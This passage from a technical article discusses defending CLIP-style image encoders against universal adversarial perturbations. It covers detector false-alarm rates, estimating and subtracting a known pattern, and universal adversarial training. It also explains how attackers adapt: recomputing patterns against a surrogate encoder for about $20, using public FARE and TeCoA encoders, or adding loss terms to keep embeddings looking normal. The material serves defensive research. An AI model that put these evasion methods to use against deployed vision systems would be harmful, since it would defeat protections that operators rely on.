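A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one upload in a thousand is attacked, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches.

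Krakover and colleagues didn't test universal perturbations, but their results give some reason for optimism. The hardest attacks to detect were those whose perturbations followed the edges in each picture, where they look less like noise. A universal pattern can't follow the edges of every picture. However, Huang's patterns contain shapes like buildings and lettering, which a text about noise or corrupted pixels may not match. The choice of text matters a great deal, since "A noisy image" was useless against every attack.

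Using the detector to protect CLIP itself would be harder. In these tests, the attacker targeted another network and changed CLIP's embedding only as a side effect. Someone attacking CLIP controls that embedding more directly and could add a loss term that keeps the ten similarities normal.

### What a fixed pattern gives the defender

Attackers reuse a universal perturbation across images, unlike a per-image one, so defenders who obtain a copy can look for it, remove it or train against it.

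A defender may easily get a copy of the pattern, since X-TransferBench is public and also includes patterns from the older attacks that Huang and colleagues compared. If the pattern is unknown, a defender who has collected $N$ images containing it can estimate it by subtracting the average of many clean images from the average of those $N$ images. The photographs mostly cancel, leaving the pattern plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is how much a pixel's value varies between photographs. If $\sigma$ is 60 steps, 900 images reduce the error to about 2 steps, while the pattern can be up to 12 steps.

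To look for a known pattern, the defender can measure how strongly it appears in an image:

$$s(x)=\frac{(x-\mu)\cdot\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean image. Adding the pattern raises this score by $\|\delta\|_2$, which is about 4,700 if all 150,528 values change by 12 steps. If pixel values varied independently by 60 steps, the scores of clean images would vary by only about 60. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so clean scores vary more, especially when the pattern has broad light and dark areas. But the calculation suggests that even a faint pattern should be easy to find when the defender has an exact copy aligned with the image. Cropping or resizing can spoil the match, so the best image to check is the one the encoder receives.

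If the defender detects a known perturbation $\delta$ in an image, subtracting it restores the original, apart from compression damage and pixel values that were clipped at black or white. The defender shouldn't subtract $\delta$ from every image, because that would add $-\delta$ to the clean ones. Subtraction can't undo a patch, because a patch replaces the pixels beneath it, but the defender can cover a known patch with a neutral colour.

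Training against universal patterns changes the order of the problem in TeCoA and FARE:

$$\min_{f_I}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\ell(x_i+\delta)$$

Universal adversarial training teaches the encoder to resist one pattern across all images instead of a different one for each. This is easier, so it should reduce accuracy on clean images less than per-image training does. Shafahi and colleagues proposed the method for ordinary classifiers, updating the pattern and the network together during training. For CLIP, a defender could use FARE's loss with a shared pattern, or build a backdoor probe from the average shift that a known pattern causes.

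These advantages shrink once the attacker computes a new perturbation. In their original study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier VGG-F on images carrying universal perturbations, then computed a new one for the fine-tuned network. It still changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning, and repeating the process brought no further improvement. They made their training perturbations in advance, so updating the perturbation throughout training might work better.

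An attacker can also make a new pattern with just one surrogate encoder and roughly $20 of computing. Blocking the published patterns would still stop people who only download them. A company can make a new pattern harder to fit by keeping its fine-tuned encoder private, but an attacker can use the public FARE and TeCoA encoders as reasonable surrogates.
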